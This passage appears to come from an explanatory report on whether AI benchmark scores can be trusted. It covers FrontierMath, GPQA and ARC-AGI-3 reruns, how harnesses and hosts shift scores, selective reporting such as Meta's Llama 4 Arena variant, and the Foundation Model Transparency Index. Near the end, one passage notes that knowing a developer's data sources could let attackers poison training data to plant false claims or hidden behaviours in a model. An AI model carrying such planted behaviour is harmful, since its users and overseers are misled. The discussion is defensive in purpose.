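Lean doesn't remove every source of error. Somebody has to translate each conjecture into Lean, and a mistranslated conjecture could be much easier than the real one. Fifty of the 68 translations came from a public library maintained by Google DeepMind. AI wrote the other 18, which Bloom reviewed. Models also have to translate their own proofs, which can be harder than finding them, so a model could solve a problem and still score zero on it. OpenAI's solution to another Erdős problem took 18 pages of ordinary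 mathematics and 1.2 million lines of Lean, mainly because it relied on a result that Lean's standard library didn't yet include.

Each model gets one attempt per problem, with at most $300 of computing and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, or 3%. The other four models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, solved none. A difference of two problems is too small to be statistically significant. But Epoch AI gave Astra further attempts, with larger budgets and varied setups, and these show that its two successes weren't due to luck.

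| Erdős problem | Astra's result | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra solved five problems across all these attempts, at a total cost of over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the official run. The score depends on the budget. Only two of the six solutions to problem 74 cost less than $100, and none of the solutions to problem 126 did. With a $100 limit, Astra would most likely have scored zero, like the other four models, unless it had worked more economically.

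Since the limit is in dollars, the score also depends on the developer's prices. Adamczewski and Bloom explain in *FrontierMath Erdős* that OpenAI hadn't published Astra's prices when they ran the test, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra actually cost about twice as much, and attempts meant to stop at $300 had used up to $572. They recalculated the costs and threw out Astra's solution to problem 1, which had cost $405. At half the price, that solution would have counted, and the same model would have scored 4%.

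Still, publishing a budget improves on most announcements of AI results in mathematics. AI companies rarely disclose how many problems they tried or how much they spent. Adamczewski and Bloom write that this leaves readers with "a numerator without a denominator". Their own figures imply a cost of about $10,000 per solved problem at the $300 limit.

The benchmark will shrink as its problems are solved. By 29 October, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), 17 of the 68 had been solved, many of them in a single OpenAI release of over 700 proofs. Later models may learn those proofs in training, so Epoch AI plans to leave out any problem solved before a model's training data ends. For a model trained on data through the end of October, 51 problems would remain.

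## Do developers' scores hold up when outsiders rerun the tests?

In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its new reasoning model, o3, had solved over 25% of the problems in FrontierMath (Fortune, 2025). When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch AI tested it on FrontierMath and got about 10%. The smaller o3-mini had already shown a similar gap, with OpenAI reporting 32% and Epoch AI measuring 11%.

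These gaps of about 15 and 21 points are too large to be chance. On problem sets of this size, the difference between two scores has a standard error of about 4 points. The errors Epoch AI later found in FrontierMath don't explain the gaps either, because they would have lowered both parties' scores.

### Why the o3 scores differed

OpenAI and Epoch AI may have tested different models, allowed different amounts of thinking, used different harnesses or set different problems. Some of these explanations are much better supported than others.

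The models certainly differed. Crouse (2025) notes in *OpenAI's o3* that the December score came from a prerelease version. Gülen (2025) reports in *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”* that ARC Prize, which had tested that version on its own puzzles, said the public o3 was "tuned for chat/product use" and had smaller compute tiers. Wenda Zhou of OpenAI agreed that the company had optimised the released model more for speed and everyday use, and said this could affect benchmark results.

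There is also good evidence that OpenAI used more test-time compute. Mark Chen, a senior OpenAI executive, said that o3 had passed 25% in "aggressive test-time compute settings". This could mean longer reasoning, many attempts combined into one answer, or both. OpenAI was varying compute on other tests at the time. For example, ARC Prize ran o3 at two compute levels at OpenAI's direction (*OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, 2024).

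The problems may have differed too, but that can't explain the whole gap. Epoch AI used 290 problems, and it thought OpenAI might have used an earlier set of 180. A score of 25% on the earlier set would mean 45 solved problems. If the later set kept those 180 and o3 failed all 110 new ones, o3 would still have scored 45/290, or about 16%. The same calculation for o3-mini gives about 20%, well above the 11% that Epoch AI measured.

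Epoch AI also suspected that OpenAI had a more powerful internal harness, but OpenAI did not describe one. For o3-mini, OpenAI said only that it had used high reasoning effort and prompted the model to use Python. Epoch AI's harness also lets models run Python, so access to Python alone probably doesn't explain the difference in scores.

Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, had the records of o3-mini's reasoning from the high-scoring run. The records were extremely long, and in them the model often caught its own mistakes and backtracked. Glazer was fairly sure that no publicly available setting could match that performance.

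| Possible cause | o3: over 25% against about 10% | o3-mini: 32% against 11% |
|---|---|---|
| Different model | Documented by ARC Prize and OpenAI | Not documented |
| More test-time compute | Documented by OpenAI | Supported by the long reasoning records |
| Different harness | Suspected by Epoch AI | Suspected by Epoch AI |
| Different problems | Possible, but too small an effect | Possible, but too small an effect |

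OpenAI had also published lower scores, with a lower bound for o3 that matched Epoch AI's 10%, as Gülen notes, and a score of 10% or less in its o3-mini announcement. Both reruns therefore roughly confirmed the lower scores rather than the ones that made headlines. Nothing here suggests that OpenAI invented the higher scores, but they came from setups that customers couldn't use, so a buyer who chose o3 for its 25% would have got a model that solved about 10%.

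Contamination would be a poor explanation for the mismatch, since it should have raised Epoch AI's score too, unless OpenAI's later changes had removed the memorized answers from the model. Some observers suspected it because OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems.

### Eight models on GPQA Diamond

The best evidence that developers' scores hold up comes from Epoch AI's reruns of GPQA Diamond. Epoch AI took eight leading models released between 2023 and 2025, each from a different developer, and compared its own scores with the published ones.

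| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Difference | Epoch AI's standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 |
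| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 |

For each model, Epoch AI divided the difference by its standard error. A result above 1.96 in either direction would have been statistically significant, but the largest was 1.0.

The test could easily have missed moderate inflation, though. With a standard error of 2.7 points, it flags a published score only if that score is at least 5.3 points too high. If every developer's score had been 4 points above Epoch AI's, only Grok 4 would have failed.

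Six of the seven GPQA scores that developers published were higher than Epoch AI's, and the average difference over all seven was 1.1 points. These seven exclude Mistral, which hadn't published a score, so Epoch AI used a third party's figure that the company had endorsed. If developers' scores were equally likely to be higher or lower than Epoch AI's, at least six of seven would be higher about 6% of the time. This is weak evidence that developers' scores are biased slightly upward.

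The standard errors in the table also aren't quite right for this comparison, because they include uncertainty from the selection of the benchmark's 198 questions. That uncertainty matters when estimating how good a model is at science in general, but the developer and Epoch AI used the same questions, so it affects both scores equally and cancels out. Only the variation between runs remains. In Miller's example, two thirds of the variance comes from inconsistency in the model's answers. If the same share applies here, the standard error is roughly 2 to 3 points for one pass through the test and well under 1 point for an average of 16.

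The 2.8-point gap for Llama 4 Maverick is therefore ordinary if Meta ran the test once, but chance is an unlikely explanation if Meta averaged 16 runs, as Epoch AI typically does. Epoch AI's comparison doesn't include the number of runs behind each published score, so it doesn't show whether the gap is surprising.

Even if the bias is real, it is small. A developer might gain a point just by knowing which settings suit its own model. Epoch AI also considered whether developers inflate their scores by asking each question many times and submitting only the most common answer, but found no sign of this.

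### How far the setup can move a score

Scores on agentic tests depend far more on the setup than scores on GPQA Diamond do, and developers and outside evaluators can easily choose different setups. Several groups have measured the effect by changing one part of the setup while keeping the model the same.

| What changed | Test | Model | Largest difference, in points | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
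| Harness | SWE-bench Verified | Kimi K2 Thinking | 15 | Epoch AI |
| Harness | SWE-bench Verified | GPT-5 | 11 | Epoch AI |
| Programming interface | tau-bench | A MiniMax model | 23 | MiniMax |
| Programming interface | SWE-bench Verified | OpenAI models | 3 | OpenAI |
| Computing resources | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | A Claude model | 6 | Anthropic |
| Memory | SWE-bench | A Claude model | 1.5 | Anthropic |

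Outside software sends requests to a model through a programming interface, or API. Most providers offer one in a format that OpenAI popularised, so an evaluator can test many models with the same code. But this common format may leave out features that a model relies on. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reported the 23-point difference on tau-bench, where a model acts as a customer service agent and a second model plays the customer. MiniMax had an interest in showing that its own interface was better, so an outside check would be useful. The result is plausible, though, since a similar change had an even larger effect on ARC-AGI-3.

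The study of computing resources began when Anthropic noticed that its Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores didn't match the public leaderboard. The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's system stopped any task that exceeded that amount, even for a moment, while the leaderboard's system allowed brief overruns.

Anthropic then ran the same model, harness and tasks with six different memory limits. Raising the limit to three times the recommended amount cut the share of tasks that crashed for technical reasons from 5.8% to 2.1%. The score barely moved, because most of those tasks would have failed anyway. Raising the limit further cut crashes by only another 1.6 points but increased the success rate by almost 4 points, because the extra memory helped the model solve problems, for example by letting it install large software packages or run demanding tests.

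One task requires fitting a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how variables affect one another. Some AI models start by installing the usual Python data science packages, and with a tight memory limit the installation crashes before they have written any code. Others write the mathematics from scratch, which needs far less memory. Which AI models do better therefore depends partly on how much memory the machine has.

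The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times as much memory raised the score by 1.54 points across 227 problems with ten attempts each. Anthropic's engineers also had the impression that scores varied with the time of day, probably because busy servers respond more slowly, but they didn't measure this. They advise readers to be sceptical of leads below 3 points on agentic leaderboards unless the test setups match.

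Technical trouble can also force a developer to leave out part of a test. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems when it tested o3 and o4-mini, because it couldn't get the rest to work on its systems. A model that solved 334 of those 477 problems would score 70%. If an outsider ran all 500 and the model solved the same 334 but failed the 23 omitted problems, it would score about 67%.

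### When the outsider is wrong

When an independent score disagrees with the developer's, the independent one may be less accurate. Outsiders can under-elicit a model, which means testing it in a way that doesn't bring out its full ability, and they have less control over the computers it runs on.

Scores are particularly hard to reproduce for open-weight models, which anyone can download. Many companies host the same model, and evaluators often pay one of them for access instead of running it themselves. Epoch AI tested several open-weight models on GPQA Diamond through different hosts, with four runs for each and everything else unchanged. If a request still failed after three retries, Epoch marked the answer wrong. Every model's score varied by host, though some varied much more than others.

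Many of the lost points came from problems in how the model was served, not from gaps in its knowledge of science. Some hosts rejected requests because too many had arrived at once. Others returned empty replies or cut answers off before the advertised length limit. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b needs more than 32,000 tokens to do the test properly, and several hosts didn't allow that many. On Amazon's Bedrock service, the same model performed equally well at low, medium and high effort because the effort setting never reached it correctly. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many hosts, was supposed to relay that setting.

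If 5% of requests fail and the evaluator counts them as wrong, a model that would have scored 80% scores 76%. This drop is larger than any gap in the GPQA comparison. Epoch AI counted errors this way to show how much hosts differ, but in its regular evaluations it normally resolves all errors before publishing a score.

Errors were more common with GLM-4.6, which was new at the time, than with established models such as Qwen3, because hosts need time to fix bugs after a release. Independent evaluators want to publish scores as soon as a model comes out, so the scores from the earliest reruns, which get the most attention, are the most likely to be too low.

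To find a host that runs an open-weight model properly, evaluators often try to reproduce a score they already know. This is sensible, but it makes the rerun less independent. If an evaluator keeps adjusting the setup until a low result rises to match the developer's, some of the agreement comes from the adjustments. This could affect close matches for the four open-weight models among the eight in Epoch AI's GPQA comparison, although Epoch AI doesn't say that it tuned those runs to the published scores.

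### Choosing which result to publish

A developer can also report a real but misleading score by testing several versions of a model and publishing the best result. The best-known case is Meta's Llama 4, from April 2025.

Meta announced Llama 4 Maverick with an Arena rating of 1417, which put it in second place, but the rating belonged to an experimental version that Meta had tuned for conversation. When Arena tested the version that people could download, it ranked 32nd. Arena said Meta should have made the difference clearer, and changed its own policies. Gülen reports that Meta admitted promoting scores for a version developers couldn't get. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist at the time of the release, later said the company had fudged the results, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

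Meta also denied a separate accusation that it had trained Llama 4 on benchmark questions. It said the uneven quality users had noticed was due to hosts that hadn't yet set the model up properly, which is at least plausible given what Epoch AI found about new models. Epoch AI's GPQA rerun came within three points of Meta's score, but that doesn't settle the accusation, because a rerun can't detect whether a model was trained on the test questions.

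*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that a few large companies could privately test many unreleased variants on Arena and publish only the results they liked. Meta tested 27 variants in the period before the Llama 4 release. The large companies also received a greater share of the voting data, which they could use to tune their models to voters' tastes.

Choosing the best of many variants raises a rating even when the variants are equally good. If 27 identical models each get a rating with a standard error of 10 points, the highest will be about 20 points too high on average. That is almost as large as the 22-point gap between the first and fourth developers in March 2026.

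Arena replied that it had been open about testing unreleased models and that any developer could submit them. It argued that the process wasn't unfair just because one company chose to test more models than another. It also saw no sense in listing models that the public couldn't use.

This defence is reasonable as long as the released model is rated on new votes, which remove the part of the private score that came from luck. Any remaining advantage is real because voters do prefer the chosen variant, and a company that tries 27 versions and releases the most popular one has improved its product. However, the model may only be better at pleasing Arena's voters, and smaller developers may not be able to afford as many attempts. The main problem with Llama 4 was that Meta advertised one variant and released another.

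Published scores can also change around a launch without any new model. OpenAI changed five scores in its GPT-6 Astra announcement after publishing it, according to The Next Web, which cites Fortune's comparison of archived copies. The FrontierMath score it listed for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 dropped from 87.8% to 78%, then rose to 83%. Astra's rate of false statements on one test went from 4.2% to 2% and back. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy use "benchmaxxing" to mean rerunning tests under different conditions until the score improves.

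OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few points with the model version, the harness and the run. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI, a data company, said that scores often change in the last hours before a launch because developers are still adjusting the setup. He suggested that companies explain what changed whenever they revise a published score. Some of the edits helped a competitor, raising two of Anthropic's scores on a health benchmark. But when a competitor's score moves by almost ten points, readers have good reason to look for a rerun before relying on a launch table.

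### Two verified scores for GPT-6.2 Astra

In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark with one harness and 70.3% with another. The two harnesses test different things, and ARC Prize verified both scores, so the gap doesn't come from a disagreement between the developer and an outsider about the results.

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the benchmark as a set of abstract, turn-based games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the goal and rules, and plan a series of moves. Humans can solve all of the games. A model scores lower the more actions it needs compared with people. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48%.

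The dispute over harnesses began in July 2026 with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which had scored 7.8%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to the official harness, which deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol could still see its past moves and some short notes, but it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record of the game passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages.

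OpenAI reran the public games with two settings that it uses in its own products: retained reasoning, which keeps the model's earlier thinking, and compaction, which summarises old messages instead of deleting them. Sol's score on those games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI says other public tests had underestimated its models for the same reason.

ARC Prize replied that it leaves out provider-specific settings to compare models fairly, according to The Decoder. Both positions are reasonable. Deleting a model's reasoning after every move is an odd way to test an agent that normally keeps it, but if each developer chooses the harness, the score partly reflects that choice.

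In September, ARC Prize began reporting scores from two harnesses. Its standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's tools for managing a long session, which for OpenAI are retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, with each harness at six levels of reasoning effort.

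| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with reasoning effort set to none, 34 points above its best score with the standard harness. The 99.9% run with the adapter also cost less than the 62.7% run with the standard harness (about $19,000 versus about $26,000), probably because the model didn't have to keep working out the same game.

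The small differences in the adapter column aren't meaningful. ARC Prize runs each setup only once, so the 99.9% at high effort may be the luckiest of six similar results. According to The Next Web, OpenAI's draft announcement gave the score as 98.6%, which matches the result at maximum effort, and the published version gave 99.9%. Repeating the runs would be expensive, since each of the 12 cost more than $17,000, well above the $10,000 limit in ARC Prize's testing policy.

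*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives both of GPT-6.2 Astra's scores and two competitors' results. ARC Prize's *Results* also lists 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2, which must come from the adapter because it is so far above the model's standard score.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

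The harness changes which model comes first. Fable 5.2 leads Astra by almost 11 points with the standard harness, while Astra is slightly ahead with the adapter. The adapter scores are also saturated, with all three models near the maximum and within 2.5 points of one another, so they are hard to rank on single runs. With the standard harness, their scores span more than 30 points.

The standard score is useful for comparing models under equal conditions. It measures how well a model performs when it has to choose on its own what to write down and remember. It is less useful for predicting the model's performance in its developer's own products, which handle much of that work.

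The 100% is the relevant score for a company that plans to use Astra through OpenAI's interface with both settings switched on. It measures what the model and OpenAI's software can do together on games of this kind. It doesn't show that Astra itself is better than Fable 5.2, because each developer designed its own tools for the adapter.

Comparing a score from one harness with a score from the other is misleading. After the GPT-6 Astra launch, many reports set its 99.9% against the 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Next Web admits that it did this too. Both figures are correct, but Sol's came from the standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%. The improvement on that harness was still large, at about 55 points, but the headlines suggested 92. ARC Prize's table of results makes the same mistake easy, because it lists the two models' 99.95% and 7.78% in the same column.

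The o3 dispute was harder to resolve because outsiders couldn't use the setup behind OpenAI's higher score. By contrast, OpenAI documents the features behind Astra's adapter score, and any programmer can switch them on.

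## What developers have stopped publishing, and why

Whether anyone can settle a dispute like the one over o3's FrontierMath score depends largely on what the developer has published, and developers have a reputation for publishing less each year. The reputation rests mainly on an annual scorecard called the Foundation Model Transparency Index. ("Foundation model" is its authors' term for a large model that many products can build on.)

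### A hundred yes-or-no questions

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scores each company and its flagship model on 100 questions. Thirty-four concern the resources that went into the model, such as training data, computing power and energy. Thirty cover the model itself and its release, and 36 cover what happens afterwards, including who uses the model and how the company enforces its rules. Each sufficient answer earns one point, so a company gets as much credit for publishing its whistleblower policy as for measuring how much of a benchmark was in its training data.

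Companies can write their own report on the 100 questions. Seven did so for 2025, and the researchers wrote the other six from public documents, with some help from an AI agent. Two researchers scored every answer independently, agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions and settled the rest by discussion. The companies could then object or disclose more, which raised their scores by 9.7 points on average. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, gained 19 points. A company's score on the Index therefore partly reflects how much work it puts into the process.

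The Index's average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40.7 in 2025, though Stanford's summaries give the 2025 figure as either 40 or 41. From 2024 to 2025, Meta fell from 60 to 31 and the French developer Mistral from 55 to 18, while IBM rose from 64 to 95, the highest score in the Index's history. The latest edition, from December 2025, covers models such as Claude 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 but none from 2026.

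Some of the 2024 rise came from a change in how the researchers collected information. In 2023 they relied on what was already public, but in 2024 they asked companies for reports, and the companies revealed new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 questions.

### How much of the fall is real

The 2024 and 2025 averages cover different sets of companies, which answered different questions. Nine companies appear in both editions. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta and Mistral lost a combined 93 points, while IBM and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, gained a combined 47. AI21 Labs lost fewer than ten. On average, the nine companies' scores fell by five or six points, about a third of the headline drop.

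The rest of the drop comes from a change in the sample. The four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5, while the five companies that left after 2024 must have averaged in the low to mid 60s.

Four well-known developers have been in all three editions and did worse than the average for the nine:

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
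| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| Average | 44.5 | 51.8 | 38.3 |

AI21 Labs and Amazon have also been in every edition, and both started very low. With them included, the average rose from 36 to 43 over the two years. The claim that "AI companies" have become less transparent since 2023 is therefore true of Meta and OpenAI, but not of the group as a whole.

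The questions also changed, and only nine of the 100 are the same as in 2024. Another 55 are new, and the researchers made the other 36 by rewriting, splitting or merging older ones. Many became harder. A company used to earn a point for any clear description of several capabilities, even a partial one, but now has to list the abilities it specifically trained for. Some became easier. Companies need to name only their five largest data sources of each kind, and if a contract forbids disclosure, they can usually get the point by saying so. Tougher marking could explain all of a five-point fall, but is unlikely to explain all of Meta's 29-point fall.

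Anthropic and Mistral wrote their own reports in 2024, but the researchers wrote them in 2025. Companies that wrote their own reports in 2025 scored an average of 54, while the others averaged 25. Secretive companies may be less willing to take part, but outsiders also can't find information that a company has never made public. So Anthropic's five-point drop may not reflect any change in its disclosure habits.

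Comparing a company's answers to the same question over time avoids most of these problems. Wan and colleagues did this and found several clear cases of companies disclosing less than before. AI21 Labs had said it trained its earlier model on 1.2 trillion tokens, but gave no figure for the new one. OpenAI had named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider, but later named none. Meta had given the type and number of chips used for Llama 2, but for Llama 4 it gave the type and total hours of use, not the number. Meta also published no technical report for Llama 4, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025).

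Those details have little to do with benchmark scores, but Amazon has stopped disclosing something more relevant. It published a protocol for labeling new versions of its Titan models and warning customers about them, but it doesn't publish one for its newer Nova family. Without such a protocol, someone who repeats a test six months later may unknowingly be testing a different model.

Only 30% of the companies contacted for Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) agreed to write a report, down from 74% the year before. One company that refused said this kind of transparency wasn't appropriate for companies that sell to other businesses, though the three top scorers all sell mainly to other businesses.

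None of this shows that developers have become more secretive about how they test models. The Index assesses whether outsiders could reproduce a company's capability tests, but the standard was unclear until 2025, when the researchers began to require the code and prompts. Only AI21 Labs and IBM met the new standard, and nobody knows how many companies would have met it a year earlier.

### Models without recipes

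Stanford's separate AI Index has a longer record of how developers release models. It uses Epoch AI's list of notable models. Of the 95 on the list from 2025, Stanford HAI found that developers released 80 without the training code and four with open-source code. In 2020 the two groups had been about the same size. (The count of 81 out of 102 given earlier differs slightly, probably because Epoch AI keeps adding models to its list.)

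Developers also publish fewer parameter counts. Parameters are the numbers in a model that training adjusts, and their total is the usual measure of the model's size. Reported counts have stayed near one trillion for three years, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose theirs for several of their largest models, so actual counts have probably grown more than reported ones. Training compute, which outsiders can estimate, has kept rising.

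Developers that let anyone download their models mostly do not publish the training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) looked at 16 notable open releases and found that none described the training data as fully as the standard definition of open source requires. Artificial Analysis, which rates models for openness, gave points for pre-training data to only two of the leading models that Stanford HAI charted, K2 Think and Olmo 3 32B Think.

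Fuller publication is possible. A Swiss public consortium released its national model with the weights, data and training code. IBM, which has a business to protect, describes its training data well enough for others to replicate it and lets outside parties such as auditors examine it. But IBM's Granite 3.3 isn't competing for the top of the leaderboards, and the companies that are would give away more by disclosing as much.

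### The reasons developers give

OpenAI's March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 set the pattern. It omitted the model's size, hardware, training compute and training data, citing competition and the safety implications of such large models. These are still the main reasons developers give.

Anthropic answered 27 of the Index's questions by saying that the information is proprietary and that it withholds it "to protect competitive advantages and intellectual property". Amazon acknowledged that it doesn't publish the answers to 33 questions. Google did the same for 30 and sometimes gave more specific reasons, which Wan and colleagues quote.

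Google's case for keeping training compute secret is that the number, together with others, "could give competitors an idea of our proprietary approach". This is easy to underrate. A common rule of thumb for the calculations needed to train a language model is

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Anyone who knows two of the three quantities can use the rule to calculate the third. A rival that learned that a model had 100 billion parameters and took 6 × 10²⁴ calculations to train could work out that its developer had used about 10 trillion tokens. This is valuable to a rival because finding a good balance between size and data takes many costly experiments. Since outsiders can already estimate compute roughly, a developer that publishes either of the other two numbers may reveal both.

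This is a good reason to withhold a model's size and the amount of data it was trained on, but not the number of attempts it got at each benchmark task.

Google argues on safety grounds that revealing where training data comes from would make the data easier to poison. Someone who knew which websites a developer collects text from could plant material there, for example to teach the next model a false claim or a hidden behaviour. Google also warns that details of a model's design could help attackers reverse-engineer it. Both risks are plausible, and they justify keeping a list of sources private.

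Those reasons don't justify silence about train-test overlap, the share of a benchmark's questions that also appear in the training data. Knowing that 3% of a test was in the training data wouldn't help someone trying to poison that data. OpenAI published information about overlap in its GPT-4 report, even though it kept the training data secret. It searched the data for passages from each exam, removed the questions that matched, and reported the lower of the scores with and without them. The method misses reworded questions, but it gave readers some evidence about overlap. No company met the 2025 Index's standard for disclosing overlap, not even IBM, which scored 95 points.

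Developers also have a reason they rarely state, which is the risk of copyright lawsuits. Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle a single case, and a list of training sources would identify possible plaintiffs. Wan and colleagues think that such lawsuits discourage disclosure. Copyright doesn't come up in the reasons they quote from Anthropic and Google, but a company worried about being sued over its data would have little to gain from saying so. Like the fear of poisoning, this is a reason to keep the sources private but a weak reason to withhold an overlap figure.

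Protecting tests from leaks is the only reason for withholding information that directly concerns testing. After auditing the SWE-bench tests, OpenAI argued that public test material ends up in training data, and Epoch AI keeps most of FrontierMath private for the same reason. Tests of dangerous abilities can also be hazardous in themselves, as a good set of questions about making a pathogen would be. It is reasonable to withhold the tasks, the answers and any transcripts that would reveal them.

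A developer could protect all of that and still publish a numbered list of tasks showing which ones each model solved. Nobody could reconstruct a task from an entry like "number 137, failed", but readers could use the list to compare models question by question, as Miller recommends.

The harness is the hardest detail to judge. Developers now sell harnesses as products, and a company may have an internal one that combines many attempts into a single answer in a new way, which would be a trade secret. But the company could still publish the number of attempts and the amount of text the model produced, and say whether customers can buy the same setup. For o3, that would have been enough to warn buyers that they couldn't buy the setup that scored 25%.

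Disclosure also takes work, and one company told the Index's researchers that its team was too busy to write a report. A company can fairly object to cleaning up the code for dozens of benchmarks before every launch, which would take a lot of time, but adding the number of attempts to a footnote takes a minute.

### More about safety, less about test code

Developers have begun to publish more about safety, even as they publish less about training. The Index found every company opaque about risks and safeguards in 2023. By 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI were earning most of the available points in both areas, even though the questions had mostly become stricter. Stricter questions could explain a decline in scores but not an improvement, so the improvement is better evidence that disclosure changed.

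The Index's results for the three leading American developers show where the new openness stops:

| Area (points available) | Anthropic, Claude 4 | OpenAI, o3 | Google, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks (5) | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Safeguards in the model (5) | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Capabilities and their tests (4) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Properties of the training data (5) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each of the three earned its only capabilities point by publishing test results when it released its model. None earned the points for releasing code and prompts, measuring overlap, or listing the abilities it had trained the model to have.

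Only four of the 13 companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, tested for risks before release and published the results at launch. Only these two and IBM reported how well their safeguards work. OpenAI has since added a supplement on sensitive conversations to its GPT-5 system card, and Wan and colleagues say it discloses much more on that subject than Anthropic does. Google published its Gemini 2.5 model card so late that British lawmakers asked about its public commitments, according to Stanford HAI.

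Newer system cards can also omit material that earlier ones included. In its GPT-4 card, OpenAI explained how human reviewers and automated systems catch people who break its rules, and when it warns, suspends or bans them. The o3 card has far less about enforcement, mainly that the model can refuse to make an image if a request may violate OpenAI's policies.

The leading developers describe their test settings in words, but each follows its own convention. Anthropic averages five trials, and OpenAI takes the best score at any effort level. Google's 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 gave scores for single attempts, with no voting among several answers, and averaged repeated runs on the smaller benchmarks.

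These descriptions help readers allow for differences in how scores were produced, such as when one is an average and another is the best of several settings. But an outsider needs the prompts and the harness code to repeat the test. Without them, outsiders can't check a two-point lead in coding, even if the card discusses safety and misuse at length.

### Which missing details matter

The missing details differ both in what they would help with and in how good the case is for withholding them.

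| Missing detail | What it would help with | Main reason for withholding it | Is the reason good enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources of training data | Detecting contamination | Competition, poisoning, lawsuits | Mostly |
| Overlap between training data and tests | Detecting contamination | No specific one | No |
| Test tasks and answers | Checking scores | Leaks | Yes, for private tests |
| Prompts and harness | Comparing models, checking scores | Competition | Sometimes |
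| Effort setting, attempts, grading rule | Comparing models, checking scores | No specific one | No |
| Exact model version | Comparing models, checking scores | No specific one | No |
| Parameter count, training compute | Neither directly | Competition | Mostly |
| Energy use | Neither directly | No agreed way to measure it | Partly |

The details that matter most for comparing scores are among the easiest to publish, and the usual reasons for secrecy don't apply to them. Training data is harder to disclose because developers have serious reasons to protect it. Reporting how much of a benchmark appears in the training data is a reasonable compromise, but readers would have to trust the developer's search. A developer can also miss overlap accidentally, such as when a forum post paraphrases a test question.

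The model version includes the precision at which the model's parameters are stored, as well as its name. Companies often lower that precision, a step called quantization, to make the model cheaper to run, but this can make it slightly worse. If a developer tests the full-precision version and sells the quantized one, customers don't get the model that was tested. The 2025 Index has a question about this but none specifically about the number of attempts, the effort setting or the margin of error, although a company that released its test code would reveal some of these. A company can therefore score well on the Index even if its benchmark results are hard to interpret.

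Parameter counts matter when comparing models of similar size. In *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models*, Agarwal and Jain (2026) wanted to compare Indian models with foreign ones of roughly similar scale as well as with the world's best. For the similar-scale group, they chose foreign models with about 12 to 50 billion active parameters (those used for each token). A model can't be included in such a comparison if its developer keeps this number secret. Buyers can usually manage without it, because a model's price and speed are public and matter more.

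Energy use figures don't help anyone decide whether a benchmark score is right, but they matter for other reasons, and the public has a fair claim to know them.

### Scores that disappear

Sometimes the score itself is missing. Developers choose which benchmarks to put in a launch table, and they seldom explain why one has gone.

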